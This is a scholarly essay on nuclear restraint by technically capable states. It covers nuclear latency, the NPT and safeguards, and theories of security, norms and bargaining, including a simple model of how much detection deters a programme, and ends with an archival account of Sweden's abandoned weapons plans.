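# Why technically capable states chose not to build nuclear weapons

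## What it means to be able to build the bomb and not build it

Nine states possess nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. *Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) counts 31 countries that developed the capacity to build a bomb at some point between 1939 and 2012, of which only ten built an arsenal. The tenth, South Africa, built a handful of weapons and later dismantled them all. According to Our World in Data's *Nuclear Weapons*, it is the only possessor to have done so.

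Forecasters in the 1960s expected dozens of nuclear-armed states, and *Never Say Never Again* (Levite, 2002–03) set out to explain why they were wrong. Restraint here means that a capable government never started a weapons programme. Scholars use "reversal" for governments that started one and then stopped, or that gave up finished weapons. The explanations differ on whether outsiders had to be able to find out what a government was doing, which matters a great deal for policy. This was necessary if the government held back because an ally threatened to leave or because it expected inspectors to catch it, but not if it simply did not want the bomb enough to build it.

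### From uranium to a weapon

In a nuclear weapon, a neutron splits a heavy atomic nucleus, releasing energy and more neutrons, which split further nuclei in a chain reaction. Only a few substances, called fissile materials, can sustain this reaction fast enough to explode. Weapons programmes have used two of them: uranium with a very high share of the isotope uranium-235, and plutonium. The builder also needs a design that forces the material together before it blows itself apart. The simplest design fires one piece of uranium into another. Plutonium needs implosion, in which conventional explosives squeeze a sphere of the metal from all sides. The builder also needs an aircraft or missile that can carry the weapon.

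*Development of uranium and plutonium based nuclear weapons* (Grape, Branger and colleagues, 2025) compares ten national programmes and describes producing the fissile material as the most challenging step. In the Manhattan Project, the American wartime effort that made the first bombs, about half the money went on plants to enrich uranium, and roughly 80 per cent went on enrichment and plutonium production together. Yet a bomb needs only a small amount of material. The US Department of Energy has stated that 4 kilograms of plutonium can make a nuclear explosive, which as a solid ball would be 7.4 centimetres across. Unofficial estimates for enriched uranium are about 12 kilograms, a ball 10.6 centimetres across.

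One route to a bomb is to enrich uranium. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, natural uranium is almost all uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction, and only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235. Gas centrifuges spin uranium in gaseous form so that the slightly heavier uranium-238 drifts outward, and long chains of them repeat the separation to raise the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors need a few per cent uranium-235, while bombs need around 90. The same machines can enrich uranium to either level, and most of the separating work goes into the first few per cent, so a country that enriches uranium for its own reactors has already done much of what a bomb would require.

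Plutonium hardly occurs in nature. It forms inside a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, and it stays in the used fuel until a chemical plant dissolves the fuel and extracts it, a step called reprocessing. Fuel that spends only a short time in the reactor yields plutonium better suited to weapons. Heavy-water reactors make short stays easy to arrange, since operators can change the fuel in some of them while the reactor runs. The United States and other suppliers exported many of these reactors for research under the Atoms for Peace initiative of the 1950s. India built a reprocessing plant beside a research reactor that Canada had supplied, had weapons-grade plutonium by 1964, and in 1974 set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion.

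States can want enrichment or reprocessing for purely civilian reasons. Pochon, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in 2026, notes that today's power reactors use only about 5 per cent of the energy potential of their fuel. Reprocessing could help recover more of it, though few countries do this. Interest in enrichment is also growing for civilian reasons. Russia holds more than 40 per cent of the world's enrichment capacity, and RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies, reports that importers are considering building their own plants as insurance. From outside, a plant built for these reasons looks much like one built to keep a weapons option open.

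The two routes also differ in how easily others can detect them. Satellites can identify a reactor by its building, cooling towers or plume of warm water. Grape and colleagues judge enrichment plants easier to hide because they can be compact and emit little, although buying vacuum parts and corrosion-resistant materials usually leaves evidence.

### Capability comes in degrees

Specialists call the ability to make a bomb nuclear latency. Pilat, in *Exploring Nuclear Latency*, the report of a 2014 workshop, defined it as having "many or all" of the technologies, facilities, materials and skills a weapon needs, short of full weaponisation. A state with many of these can be years behind a state with all of them, and treating the two alike causes much confusion. In 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), said that by some estimates 40 or more countries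 had the know-how to produce weapons if they had the fissile material. Sagan (2010), in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, found that the Austrian government left out the condition about fissile material when it repeated the remark, and that Greenpeace turned it into a claim that 35 to 40 countries could build a bomb within months.

Scholars made a similar mistake when they tried to measure capability. Stephen Meyer, in a 1984 book, credited 34 states with a latent capability, based on indicators such as steel output, nitric acid production and car assembly. Richard Stoll's later update counted 48, partly by assuming that any state could buy uranium on the open market. By that measure North Korea did not qualify in 1992, although it had already taken plutonium-bearing fuel out of its reactor. Sagan found that a 2007 data set by Jo and Gartzke rated Trinidad and Tobago closer to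 a bomb in 2001 than North Korea, which tested one in 2006. He concluded that these measures estimate, at best, whether a country could eventually build a bomb without outside help, which no nuclear-armed state has ever done. They do not estimate how long it would take, which depends mostly on fissile material.

*Swords from Plowshares* (1977), by Albert Wohlstetter and colleagues, sorted states without nuclear weapons by the fissile material and reactors they already had. Nine had full access to fissile material and could, it estimated, make a bomb within a year: Japan, West Germany, South Africa, Belgium, Taiwan, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada and Sweden. Fifteen more had a reactor but no separated material and would need about four years, and all other states would need at least six. These were engineers' estimates based on American experience, and Sagan thinks the six-year figure is too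 low. A 2005 survey by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which he also reviews, used the record of many countries. Of 18 that took an interest in centrifuges, seven reached production, after an average of 14 years. Thirteen of 19 succeeded at reprocessing, after an average of ten years.

A "technically capable state" here means one with the industry, scientists and nuclear facilities to make a bomb within some years of deciding to. The definition is loose because the time needed also depends on politics. Saddam Hussein's Iraq hurried, while in 1960s Egypt Gamal Abdel Nasser kept the nuclear budget small, partly because an ally of his chief rival ran the programme.

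### Exploring, pursuing, acquiring

The usual way to describe a country's path is in stages. Our World in Data's *Country position on nuclear weapons* defines them as follows:

- A country *considers* nuclear weapons if its leaders explore whether acquiring them is possible and desirable, or if it builds up relevant capabilities without a dedicated programme.
- It *pursues* them if it has an active programme to acquire them, or to be able to construct them on short notice.
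- It *possesses* them once it has an explosive device that it can deliver. A test is neither necessary nor sufficient.

By this definition, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine never possessed nuclear weapons, because they had no operational control of the Soviet warheads left on their soil in 1991.

The classification rests on *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek, 2017), which lists 31 countries that at least explored a weapons programme. Of these, 17 launched one and ten acquired deliverable weapons, so fourteen went no further than exploration and seven began work without finishing. About twenty countries have turned back, excluding the nine that now have nuclear weapons and Iran and Syria, which Our World in Data lists as the only recent cases of pursuit and consideration. Of those twenty or so, only South Africa had an arsenal to give up. Summaries of Bleek's paper differ slightly,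 with one giving 16 programmes and another 17.

Bleek and the *Almost nuclear* data set both arrive at 31 states by coincidence, since he counted states by interest in the bomb and the data set counts them by capacity. Interest and capacity do not always go together. Wohlstetter estimated that Belgium, Canada and the Netherlands were all within a year of a bomb, yet none of them is among the cases of nuclear exploration in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* (Monteiro and Debs 2014). Indonesia, by contrast, announced in the mid-1960s that it meant to acquire the bomb but apparently never considered investing in the technology.

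It can be hard to say when a weapons programme began. South Africa approved research into peaceful nuclear explosions, meant for civil uses such as excavation, in 1971, but officials disagree about when this became a weapons programme. NTI's *South Africa Nuclear Overview* reports that F. W. de Klerk, the president who ended the programme, dated the decision to 1974, as did IAEA officials. The former head of the country's Atomic Energy Corporation said 1977, and officials of the state arms manufacturer said 1978. Sweden's programme is hard to date for a different reason. Its defence research agency started work in 1945, but, as Physics Today's *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb* recounts, only a small circle of politicians, officers and scientists discussed the plans until the commander-in-chief argued for the weapon publicly in 1954.

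Some governments also avoid deciding. Levite called this hedging, a strategy between pursuing the bomb and giving it up, in which a state keeps the ability to build one fairly quickly. Narang (2017), in *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation*, treats hedging as one of four ways of pursuing the bomb, so scholars can disagree about whether the same country is a case of restraint or proliferation. Sagan adds that leaders may be genuinely undecided, and he prefers the term "nuclear ambivalence" where others see concealment.

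Those cautions apply to the table, which lists nine countries that made some progress toward the bomb but do not have it today. The years of interest in nuclear weapons come from Monteiro and Debs. Details for Australia come from Broderick (2017), for South Korea from the Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*, and for Brazil's secret programme from Sublette, whose online archive is a weaker source than the others. The last column gives Wohlstetter's estimates.

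| State | Years of interest | How far it got | End | Time to a bomb, as of 1977 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 1954–69 | Reactors; land for a reprocessing plant | Signed the non-proliferation treaty, 1968 | 1 year |
| Switzerland | 1946–69 | Interest in tactical weapons; no bomb | 1969 | 4 years |
| West Germany | 1957–58 | Talks with France and Italy on joint production | 1958 | 1 year |
| Australia | 1956–61, 1967–72 | Tried to procure weapons, then sought its own capability | 1972 | 4 years |
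| South Korea | 1959–76 | Programme authorised in 1974; sought French reprocessing technology | Suspended December 1976; some activity continued | 4 years |
| Taiwan | 1967–77, 1987–88 | Two programmes, no weapon | 1977 under US pressure; again in 1988 | 1 year |
| Argentina | 1968–90 | Pilot reprocessing; secret enrichment plant | Joint declaration with Brazil, 1990 | 4 years |
| Brazil | 1953–90 | Secret programme from 1978 | Joint declaration with Argentina, 1990 | 4 years |
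| South Africa | 1969–79 (to first weapon) | Six weapons | Dismantled them around 1990; joined the treaty in 1991 | 1 year |

Several entries are open to dispute. Broderick dates Australia's two phases to 1956–63 and 1964–72. Monteiro and Debs include Argentina but doubt that it ever sought a weapon.

### The treaty and the inspectors

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had exploded a device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other member renounces nuclear weapons and accepts safeguards, under which IAEA inspectors check a country's accounts of its nuclear material against what they find on site. In return, the treaty promises access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five undertake to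 negotiate towards disarmament. Safeguards are meant to give early warning, but they do not physically stop a government from using its material, and a member may withdraw on ninety days' notice. The treaty also does not forbid enrichment or reprocessing, which is why Wohlstetter's group warned of states "nearing the bomb without breaking promises not to make it".

According to an essay reprinted by Bunk, the early treaty lacked effective verification, and France, China, Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa stayed outside it. Some states outside the treaty accepted safeguards only on particular facilities. Pakistan, for example, could choose which of its plants to declare.

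### Supply, demand and what counts as evidence

Supply-side control means denying a state the materials, equipment or knowledge it needs. The idea is as old as the bomb. Wellerstein's *Nuclear Proliferation* describes how Manhattan Project officials tried to secure the rights to all significant known deposits of uranium ore. Today the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting states, keeps lists of goods its members should control. Demand-side restraint means that the state does not want the bomb enough to accept the drawbacks of building it. A conditional bargain falls between the two, because a government that does want the bomb gives it up for a reward or to escape a threat. The other party then needs a way to check whether that government has kept its word.

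Cases are hard to attribute to supply or demand alone because the two affect each other. In *Spreading Temptation*, Matthew Fuhrmann examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements from 1950 to 2000 and found that even training scientists or supplying a research reactor made a recipient more likely to seek weapons. Demand may therefore rise or fall with how easily a state can get the technology. Sagan complains that the habit of studying supply and demand separately has hidden this effect. Levite credits the small number of nuclear states mainly to a political climate created by the United States, which could have worked through either supply or demand.

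The best evidence on what governments wanted is in their archives, which record ministers' private arguments. Levite (2019) insists that the study of reversal depends on high-quality primary data of this kind. But archives open late and unevenly. Jim Walsh's pioneering study of Australia's nuclear ambitions came out in 1997, two years before the cabinet minutes of the Gorton government became public. Comparative studies of leaders or ruling coalitions in several countries can test whether a motive found in one archive matters elsewhere, but they have only a dozen or so cases and far more possible causes. Statistical work covers nearly every country and year, but it has only ten acquisitions to explain, and its indicators can rank Trinidad and Tobago above North Korea. Surveys show whether people regard the bomb as wrong, but they mostly ask the public hypothetical questions, whereas a few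 officials usually made the real decisions in secret.

Intelligence files are the most direct evidence of whether restraint depended on being watched, because they show what outsiders knew and when. But they omit programmes that nobody noticed, and their estimates underestimated some programmes and overestimated others. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had been much closer to a weapon than the CIA had thought. Washington also suspected Argentina of running a bomb programme that, on Monteiro and Debs's reading, never existed.

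## Theory: the reasons to refrain, and which of them need detection

*Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (Sagan 1996) compares three explanations, based on security, domestic politics and norms. Most American officials and scholars in the mid-1990s thought the security explanation was obviously right: a state would seek nuclear weapons if it faced a grave military threat and had no other way to meet it, and a state without such a threat would willingly do without them. Sagan argued that this explains some cases well and others badly. Each of the three explanations gives different reasons for a government to hold back, and not all of those reasons depend on detection.

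### Security, politics and norms

In Sagan's security model, states have no higher authority to protect them, so a state must respond when a rival acquires the bomb. Strong states build their own, while weaker ones look for a nuclear ally and then worry whether it would risk its own cities for them. States refrain when the threat fades or the ally's promise is believable. The NPT helps states coordinate restraint. Each would most like to be the only nuclear power in its region, but since that is unlikely, it will refrain as long as its neighbours do. Membership makes this safer because each government can expect some warning if a neighbour breaks out. This kind of restraint requires detection, mainly of the neighbour's programme.

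Sagan criticized the evidence used to explain nuclear decisions by security threats. Leaders like to explain their choices as serving national security, and scholars tend to work backwards from a decision to the threat that "must" have caused it, or, when a state gives up the bomb, to a threat that eased. He pointed to Europe in the 1950s, where France, West Germany, the Netherlands, Italy, Switzerland, Belgium, Norway and Sweden all faced Soviet power and had grounds to doubt that Washington would use nuclear weapons on their behalf, but of these only France built a bomb.

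In the domestic politics model, a weapons programme thrives when the people who gain from it form a coalition strong enough to steer the government, and stalls when they lose. These people are scientists in state laboratories, parts of the armed forces, and politicians who can win votes with the programme. India did not start a crash programme after China's first test in 1964. Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri thought a bomb too expensive, while Homi Bhabha, the head of the atomic energy commission, lobbied for one. Bhabha's successor opposed all nuclear explosives and halted the preparations. India tested in 1974, after the successor had died and when Indira Gandhi's government was deeply unpopular. The defence minister reportedly learned of the decision ten days before the test. Sagan conceded that this does not prove a domestic motive, and that nobody had a developed theory of when such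 coalitions win. Etel Solingen's work on economic opening is an attempt at one.

In the norms model, a nuclear weapon is a symbol, like the national airline that many poor countries run because a modern state is supposed to have one. Sagan argued that the NPT changed what the symbol meant. In the 1960s a nuclear test admitted a country to a prestigious club, but by the 1990s it was more respectable to belong to the treaty. Maria Rublee later used norms like these to explain nuclear restraint in general.

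Ukraine was Sagan's main example. It had more than 4,000 nuclear weapons on its soil when the Soviet Union collapsed, and public support for keeping them rose from 18 per cent in May 1992 to as much as 45 per cent in the summer of 1993. Yet parliament voted overwhelmingly in November 1994 to join the treaty as a non-nuclear state, and the last warheads left by June 1996. In 1990 Ukraine had promised to be non-nuclear as a way to assert its independence from Moscow, so anyone who wanted to keep the weapons had to argue for breaking a commitment. The most recent states to seek the bomb were North Korea, Iran and Iraq, so joining them offered little prestige. Western governments also made clear that keeping the arsenal would be economically costly. Economic pressure could have worked on a government that did not care about the norm, but Sagan argues that the treaty made it easier for Western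 governments to coordinate the threat and for Ukraine to accept their money.

Debs and Monteiro (2016), in *Nuclear Politics*, are more sceptical that norms explain restraint. Six of today's nine nuclear states had the bomb before the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, and a norm that did not yet exist cannot explain why those six built it while others refrained. Debs and Monteiro also suspect that much of what Rublee calls persuasion was coercion by the nuclear powers.

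### Willingness and opportunity

Monteiro and Debs's own theory, first set out in 2014, keeps security as the motive but also considers the states that might interfere. A government must be *willing* to build, meaning that the gain in security exceeds the cost of the programme. It must also have the *opportunity*, meaning that no adversary will destroy the programme before it succeeds. An adversary will attack only if it expects a nuclear-armed rival to leave it worse off than the attack would. In that case, the threat of attack is credible even if nobody states it.

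Three things decide whether a state meets both conditions. The first is the level of threat it faces. A state under little threat would gain little security from nuclear weapons to set against their cost. Debs and Monteiro think this is why most states have never tried to build them.

A state with strong conventional forces has less need of the bomb, but attacking it would do its adversaries great harm, so it can usually build one if a threat is serious enough to make it want to. A weak state would gain far more from the bomb, so its adversary has more to lose by waiting, and a strike would do the adversary less harm. Weak states without a protector therefore want the bomb most and are least able to complete one. Debs and Monteiro find no case in which such a state succeeded.

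A reliable ally that protects all of a state's security interests removes its reason to build nuclear weapons. An ally that protects only some of them leaves that reason in place and gives the state an opportunity to build, because its protection makes attacking the state riskier. A state can therefore build the bomb only if it faces a serious threat and has either conventional strength or an ally it cannot fully rely on.

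The theory also divides an ally's tools into "carrots" and "sticks". Carrots, such as troop deployments and public pledges, reduce a protégé's willingness to build nuclear weapons. Sticks ultimately depend on a threat to withdraw protection, and they work only on a protégé that would be exposed without it, since a strong one could keep building alone. Gene Gerzhoy and Alexander Lanoszka have both examined how far American pressure of this kind explains West Germany's restraint.

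In this theory, detection affects opportunity, because an adversary cannot strike a programme it does not know about. Debs and Monteiro accept that a weak state could in principle build a bomb in secret and present it as an accomplished fact, but they say this has never happened and is very unlikely given modern surveillance.

The theory's weak point is its measure of threat. Monteiro and Debs count a country as an adversary if the government itself saw it as a direct threat that could warrant nuclear weapons. That is reasonable, but it means that "no state has acquired the bomb without a serious threat" is partly a claim about what leaders feared. Jacques Hymans, who explains nuclear choices by leaders' ideas of their nation, could accept that claim and still ask where the fear came from.

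### Three routes to restraint

For the question of detection, it helps to regroup these explanations by what would happen if nobody were watching.

Some governments do not want nuclear weapons enough to build them, even if they could do so in perfect secrecy. The threat they face may be mild, an ally may already provide what the bomb would, the coalition in favour of building may have lost, or the leaders may think nuclear weapons wrong or degrading.

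Other states want the bomb but give it up in exchange for protection, trade or money. This bargain works only if there is some chance that cheating would be discovered, because otherwise the government could take the reward and build the bomb anyway.

In the remaining cases, someone discovers the programme and stops it by sabotage, air strikes or cutting off supplies. These cases depend on detection, as does the restraint of a government that never starts a programme because it expects to be caught.

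Historians have difficulty telling a government deterred in advance from one that was never interested. Miller (2014) argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* that since the late 1970s, when Congress made American sanctions a credible threat, sanctions have failed to halt programmes already under way but have deterred vulnerable states from starting one. If Miller is right, some states that seem to have refrained voluntarily did so because they expected to be caught and punished.

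### How much detection is enough: a worked example

The quantities here are illustrative and do not describe any real country. Let B be the value of the bomb to a government, C the cost of building it, L the loss it suffers if others discover the programme, and d the chance that they do. Suppose that discovery does not stop the programme. Building is then worth B − C − dL on average, and the government refrains when that is negative.

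If B is less than C, the sum is negative and the government refrains even when d is zero. If B is greater than C, it refrains only when d is greater than (B − C)/L. C is 8 throughout the table.

| Value of the bomb (B) | Loss if discovered (L) | Chance of discovery needed for restraint |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20 | None |
| 10 | 20 | Above 0.1 |
| 18 | 20 | Above 0.5 |
| 18 | 40 | Above 0.25 |
| 10 | 40 | Above 0.05 |
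| 18 | 8 | No chance is high enough |

A security guarantee lowers B because the ally already supplies part of the protection the bomb would bring. If the guarantee lowers B from 18 to 10, the chance of discovery needed to deter the government falls from one in two to one in ten. If it lowers B to 6, detection stops mattering. Dependence on an ally or on foreign trade raises L because the government has more to lose, and doubling L halves the chance needed. With B at 10 and L doubled, a government that would otherwise have been hard to deter refrains at a one-in-twenty risk of discovery, which even a mediocre intelligence service might provide.

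The last row represents the strong protégé that Debs and Monteiro describe. It would lose so little if discovered that it would build in the open. Threats won't stop it, so an ally has to lower B instead. Carrying out a threat of abandonment can also backfire, because a government that loses its protector wants the bomb more.

If discovery also stopped the programme, the government would lose B as well as L, and the threshold would fall to (B − C)/(B + L). With B at 18 and L at 20, it drops from 0.5 to about 0.26. In both versions, d is the government's own estimate of the chance of discovery, so a government that underestimates the chance may build when it should not, and one that overestimates it may refrain even though nobody is watching.

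### What the models of bargaining assume

*The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements* (Spaniel 2019) uses game theory to identify three reasons for a state not to build nuclear weapons. A rival may credibly threaten preventive war, or the programme may cost too much. If neither is true, the rival may offer concessions in line with what the bomb would have won. The rival keeps up the concessions because the state would start building if they stopped.

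A bargain can work without detection if the rival offers enough, as Spaniel points out in a post on the blog Duck of Minerva. If a state already receives nearly everything it could extract with a bomb, building one adds less than it costs. Suppose a bomb would win concessions worth 10 and costs 8 to build. If the rival concedes slightly more than 2 of that 10 now, building would add less than 8, so the state would have no reason to build. Detection is still necessary when a reward does not reduce what the state would gain from a bomb, and the state refrains only because it could lose the reward.

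Such offers have limits, because a rival will not concede more than it would lose by fighting. When the bomb is cheap to build, the concessions needed to stop a state from building it may exceed that loss. With perfect information, the threat of war would then deter building. Without perfect information, Spaniel explains, the state sometimes builds and the rival sometimes attacks, occasionally when there is no programme to destroy. *Bargaining Over the Bomb* (Spaniel 2016) adds that a state that expects to lose its ability to build has reason to doubt that the concessions will continue afterwards.

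Spaniel also disagrees with Debs and Monteiro about what inspectors are for. Spaniel thinks they mainly make building more expensive. They rule out the cheapest sites, so a cheat has to work somewhere slower and costlier, and a smaller bribe is enough to dissuade it. Debs and Monteiro stress the information that inspections provide. If inspections are revealing enough, a state knows it would be caught and does not try. In the worked example, the first effect raises C and the second raises d, so inspectors could push C above B even if they never caught anyone.

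Bas and Coe model a rival that sees a programme's progress imperfectly and waits to attack until the bomb seems imminent, which allows for surprise acquisitions and mistaken wars. In *Give Peace a (Second) Chance* (Bas and Coe 2018), deals tend to come either early, when a programme is rudimentary, or late, when the rival thinks it is close to success. Late deals must be more generous, and they are enforced by immediate conflict rather than by the sanctions that enforce early ones. A government that foresees a late deal may turn down an early one and keep working.

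The most explicit treatment of monitoring is Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. A state can spend k in each period on a weapon, with a chance λ of success, while its rival has a chance τ of detecting the work. A deal under which the state stays closed to inspectors is possible only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here δ is the weight both sides put on the next period, S is the value that the deal creates by avoiding arming or conflict, and G is how much better off the state would be with the weapon than after being punished. The left side is what a state can expect to lose by cheating, and it includes λ because success also reveals the cheating. The right side is what the state can expect to gain. The inequality extends the worked example to many periods, with G, k and S in place of B, C and L. A state that is better at nuclear technology has a higher λ and needs closer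 monitoring.

If the rival's own spies and satellites are not good enough, the state can let inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman prove that some level of access short of perfect monitoring would always support a deal, provided that inspection reveals nothing else of military use. Inspection usually does reveal other things of military use. Verifying a ban on producing fissile material means inspecting a few large plants, whereas verifying a ban on assembling warheads could mean searching many military bases. In their account of Iraq before 2003, Saddam Hussein had suspended his weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspections because he feared that the United States would use them to help overthrow him.

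Benson and Wen (2012) compared two models, one in which governments can arm in secret and one in which inspectors can verify what they do. In most circumstances, inspections lead to peace and non-proliferation more often, but in a limited range of cases both sides are better off when a rival is left in doubt.

These results apply to states that want the bomb. Coe and Vaynman assume that the state would arm without a deal, and set aside the opposite case as "uninteresting" because no deal would be needed. That is sensible for a theory of arms control, but it excludes the governments whose restraint needs no monitoring, which on Debs and Monteiro's account are the majority. In their 2015 study of the NPT, Coe and Vaynman connect the two groups, arguing that the superpowers had to coerce some states into compliance and could do so only because most others complied voluntarily.

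## Archival evidence: Sweden and Switzerland, neutral states without an alliance

Sweden and Switzerland stayed outside NATO and had no ally that could order them to stop work on nuclear weapons. Both regarded the Soviet Union as the likely attacker, and senior officers in both countries asked for nuclear weapons in the 1950s. Their restraint should therefore be hard to explain by an ally's promises or threats, unless there was an unwritten promise, as some writers believe of Sweden. Both governments have since opened many of their files.

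### Sweden's plan for a bomb

Swedish neutrality rested on strong armed forces. *Had There Been a War* (1994), the government Commission on Neutrality Policy's report on secret military contacts with the West, recounts how Sweden's talks with Denmark and Norway on a defence union collapsed in January 1949. The talks failed because Norway wanted a link to the Western powers and Sweden did not. Denmark and Norway joined NATO, and Sweden stayed outside any alliance.

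Within weeks of Hiroshima, Sweden's military leadership asked the new National Defence Research Institute what the bomb meant for the country. *Sweden and the Bomb* (Jonter, 2001) draws on the institute's declassified files and finds that its main aim was protection against attack, but that it also looked into making weapons from the start. The institute took part in five studies of the question between 1948 and 1965. The Swedish nuclear inspectorate commissioned Jonter's work to show the IAEA that weapons research had ended, so it had an interest in that conclusion. Jonter nevertheless contradicts an earlier official inquiry on whether the researchers had kept to the limits set for them.

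Sweden planned to use plutonium. It had large deposits of low-grade uranium, and heavy-water reactors can run on natural uranium, so it would not have to buy enriched fuel from a supplier who attached conditions. The state-controlled company AB Atomenergi, whose civilian aims later conflicted with the institute's, would build power reactors and a reprocessing plant. The reactors would also produce plutonium for weapons if their fuel was changed often. In 1955 the institute concluded that it could make a bomb if it had the plutonium. It aimed for 100 tactical weapons, mainly for use against an invasion.

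Heavy water was a weak point because the planners needed a supply that no foreign seller had the right to inspect. According to a 1961 military study, the Ågesta reactor near Stockholm could produce 18 to 20 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for two weapons. But first Sweden would have to replace 26 tonnes of American heavy water, because using it for weapons would violate a 1956 agreement with Washington.

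In 1962 a Swedish military planning group estimated that 100 nuclear weapons would cost between 1.1 and 2 billion kronor, depending on the reactor and the means of delivery. This was about 5 per cent of defence spending over ten years, and the group thought the forces could manage without significant cuts elsewhere. It expected the first weapon in 1972, six years later than a 1959 estimate, because the civilian reactors had fallen behind schedule.

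### A decision put off

After the commander-in-chief, Nils Swedlund, publicly argued for a Swedish bomb in 1954, the political parties had to take sides. The Conservatives wanted it, the Liberals leaned towards it, and the governing Social Democrats were split. Tage Erlander, the prime minister, had studied some physics and at first favoured the bomb. The Social Democrats' women's federation, led by Inga Thorsson, became the bomb's strongest opponent.

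In February 1956 Erlander asked the party board to wait. He argued that the government did not yet know enough about the technical requirements, and that a Swedish decision would complicate disarmament talks between the United States and the Soviet Union. Thorsson replied that her federation would oppose the bomb publicly, and she and a cabinet minister, Ulla Lindström, walked out. The board put the decision off until 1958.

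That July the government offered parliament two research programmes, one to develop a weapon and one to study protection against nuclear attack. Parliament approved the second. In December 1959 a party committee drawn from both camps recommended waiting until at least the mid-1960s. Its secretary, Olof Palme, who later became prime minister, found the compromise. Jonter's Japanese-language paper on the Swedish reversal, *スウェーデンと原爆* (2020), reports that the Liberals and the Centre Party took a similar position within days, leaving the Conservatives as the only party still pressing for the bomb.

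The government called this policy "freedom of action". It banned research aimed directly at making a weapon, but the line between protection research and weapon design was unclear. The journalist Christer Larsson later accused a small circle of ministers, officers and researchers of deceiving the public and parliament. Olof Forssberg, a defence ministry lawyer who led a government inquiry in 1987, found that the institute had always kept to the rules. Jonter disagrees with both. Members of parliament could have learned about the work through their defence committee, though most did not. But the institute exceeded its instructions a few times, for example when it obtained detailed plans for a plutonium factory in 1960, including a site and costs. In 1962 the government dropped the ban from its annual instructions without explanation. Jonter suspects the government did not want to risk asking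 parliament for wider powers.

Waiting kept the option open for the military, but it also gave opponents time to organise. In 1958, 21 writers, academics and church leaders signed a petition that grew into a national campaign. Trade unions, churches and temperance groups joined the opposition. According to Jonter's article in Physics Today, 40 per cent of Swedes supported a Swedish bomb in 1957 and 36 per cent opposed it. By 1965, support had fallen to 17 per cent and opposition had risen to 69 per cent.

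Erlander changed his mind during the same years. The diary of his foreign minister, Östen Undén, records Erlander saying in December 1957 that he had once favoured tactical nuclear weapons but was now close to opposing them. In 1961 he told Undén that a bomb would make Sweden more vulnerable. Undén had long argued that it could provoke a preventive Soviet attack, and *Atomic Bombast* (Cole 1996) reports a Soviet warning that there was no such thing as a "neutral" nuclear deterrent. The papers do not settle how far strategic arguments persuaded Erlander and how far he was protecting his party. His doubts appeared only after the split, but he voiced them in private, where he had less reason to posture.

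### How close Sweden came

Archival records contradict the popular claim, repeated in The National Interest's *Meet the Saab 36*, that Sweden was once only six months from a bomb, with all the plutonium or uranium it needed, and lacked only the aircraft. The defence research institute used about 0.7 kilograms of plutonium in its entire history, borrowed from another European country, and never more than half a kilogram at a time. A bomb takes about 4 kilograms. Sweden cancelled the aircraft, the Saab 36 bomber, in 1957, while it was still being designed.

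In 1965 Swedish military planners estimated that production would take 5.5 years from the decision to begin, down from their previous estimate of seven. Jonter (2010), in *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968*, therefore puts the country within a few years of a weapon by 1968. Sweden had the knowledge and most of the resources, but it had no reprocessing plant or secure supply of heavy water, and its aircraft needed further work before they could carry the bombs. Cole's statement that "everything was in place" by the late 1950s is more accurate about Sweden's scientific knowledge than about its production facilities. Larsson's claim that Sweden had finished all preparations for a weapons programme by 1965 is also hard to reconcile with the lack of a plutonium plant. A little doubt remains because the most secret files stayed closed for longer. Arms Control Wonk (2009),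 a specialist blog, expected their release only in the early 2020s.

### The officers change their minds

The armed forces had been united behind Swedlund, but that unity weakened as each service considered its own interests. The army and navy feared that the air force would take most of the nuclear money, while the air force feared that the program would threaten its new fighter. American strategists under President Kennedy were also moving away from the doctrine of massive early nuclear use, which led Swedish planners to reconsider how much a few tactical weapons would be worth. In 1965 the commander-in-chief called the bomb a political matter and asked only for research funds.

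Only three years earlier, the planning group had judged that the forces could afford 100 weapons. The total cost had not risen much, at 1.95 billion kronor in 1965, but the services now weighed it against the aircraft and ships they were waiting for. Cole similarly argues that Sweden's budget as a whole could not cover a welfare state, strong conventional forces and a nuclear arsenal together.

Late in 1965 the defence staff made a last attempt to keep the option open. It proposed design work and stocks of heavy water and uranium, to shorten the time to a bomb if parliament ever approved one. The government refused in its 1966 budget, and Jonter regards that refusal as the practical end of the programme. A 1968 defence bill declared that nuclear weapons were not in Sweden's interest. Sweden signed the NPT on 19 August that year and ratified it in January 1970, confirming a choice the government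 had already made. The institute closed its plutonium work soon afterwards, and its remaining heavy water was eventually poured down the drain.

### American uranium and an unwritten guarantee

American policy worked on Sweden in two ways, and the evidence for one is much better than for the other.

Starting in the late 1950s, the United States sold enriched uranium so cheaply that Sweden's own natural uranium could not compete. Buyers had to accept inspection and promise not to use the fuel for weapons. The Marviken reactor, the planners' preferred source of plutonium, therefore stopped being a possible weapons plant when economics favoured American fuel. Officers discussed switching it back to natural uranium, but noted that they could hardly hide the change. The risk of detection closed the cheap route of hiding a military purpose inside a civilian one, but it did not stop a secret programme.

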